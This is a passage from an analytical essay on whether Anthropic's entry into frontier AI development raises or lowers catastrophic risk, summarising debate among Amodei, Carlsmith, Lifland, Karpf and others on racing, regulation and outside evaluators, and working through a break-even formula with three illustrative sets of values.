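Anthropic's defenders reply that other companies would continue the race without it. Amodei thinks a complete halt is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Carlsmith rejects the argument that Anthropic should follow the rule it wants every developer to follow, because some competitors say they would race regardless of what others did.

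Lifland disagrees with Amodei about how much care can achieve in the time available. Amodei thinks the right choices could make the risks "very small". Lifland thinks that would take many years of slower development, far longer than the United States' lead over China, and would therefore probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate one. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If Lifland is right, AI that arrived within the next few years would be very dangerous even if the most careful lab built it, which limits how large m can be.

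Karpf does not want an AI company to design the system that regulates it, even granting that Amodei is sincere and better than some of his rivals. Supervisors inside banks have influence because governments require banks to have them and can impose heavy fines. But evaluators who depend on Anthropic's goodwill might be outmatched, or might hope to work there later for far more money. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse.

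Amodei's November proposals partly address this. He would make evaluators and testing compulsory, and let the government block the public release, training or internal use of dangerous models. Lifland supports giving the government that power, despite the poor state of risk assessment, because he trusts companies even less to weigh their own risks. Until such a law passes, Anthropic makes these decisions itself. Carlsmith agrees with the principle behind Karpf's objection, and thinks no private company should be in a position to impose this kind of risk on everyone. A favourable result from the break-even formula would not answer that objection, because the formula measures whether people are safer, not whether they agreed to the risk.

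### Three sets of values

The values below are illustrative guesses, broadly compatible with the evidence above. The assumed risk of catastrophe without Anthropic is 40 percent, and the assumption is that only the winner's AI can cause one. Shortening takeoff by a month adds 2 percentage points to the risk, and starting it a month earlier adds 0.3.

| Term | Least favourable to Anthropic | Middle | Most favourable |
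|---|---|---|---|
| Win probability (w) | 15% | 25% | 40% |
| Safety margin (m) | 5 points | 10 points | 20 points |
| Takeoff months lost | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Earlier months lost | 12 | 4 | 2 |
| Risk added by acceleration (av) | 7.6 points | 3.2 points | 1.6 points |
| Precautions rivals copy (s) | 1 point | 2 points | 5 points |
| Precautions rivals drop (c) | 4 points | 2 points | 1 point |
| Overall risk with Anthropic | 49.4% | 40.7% | 31.2% |
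| Verdict | Clearly harmful | Slightly harmful | Clearly beneficial |

The middle verdict is too close to break-even to mean much. If rivals copied precautions worth 3 points instead of 2, Anthropic would just break even, and nobody can measure imitation that precisely.

The favourable verdict depends on the assumption that only the winner is dangerous. If three equally dangerous rivals instead produce the 40 percent risk together, Anthropic's entry could raise the total even if its hazard is half as large as each of theirs. With the most favourable values for acceleration and imitation, the rivals' combined risk falls to 37.6 percent, but Anthropic's hazard brings the total to about 43 percent. To break even, Anthropic would have to be less than a quarter as dangerous as each rival, or persuade them to become several points safer still.
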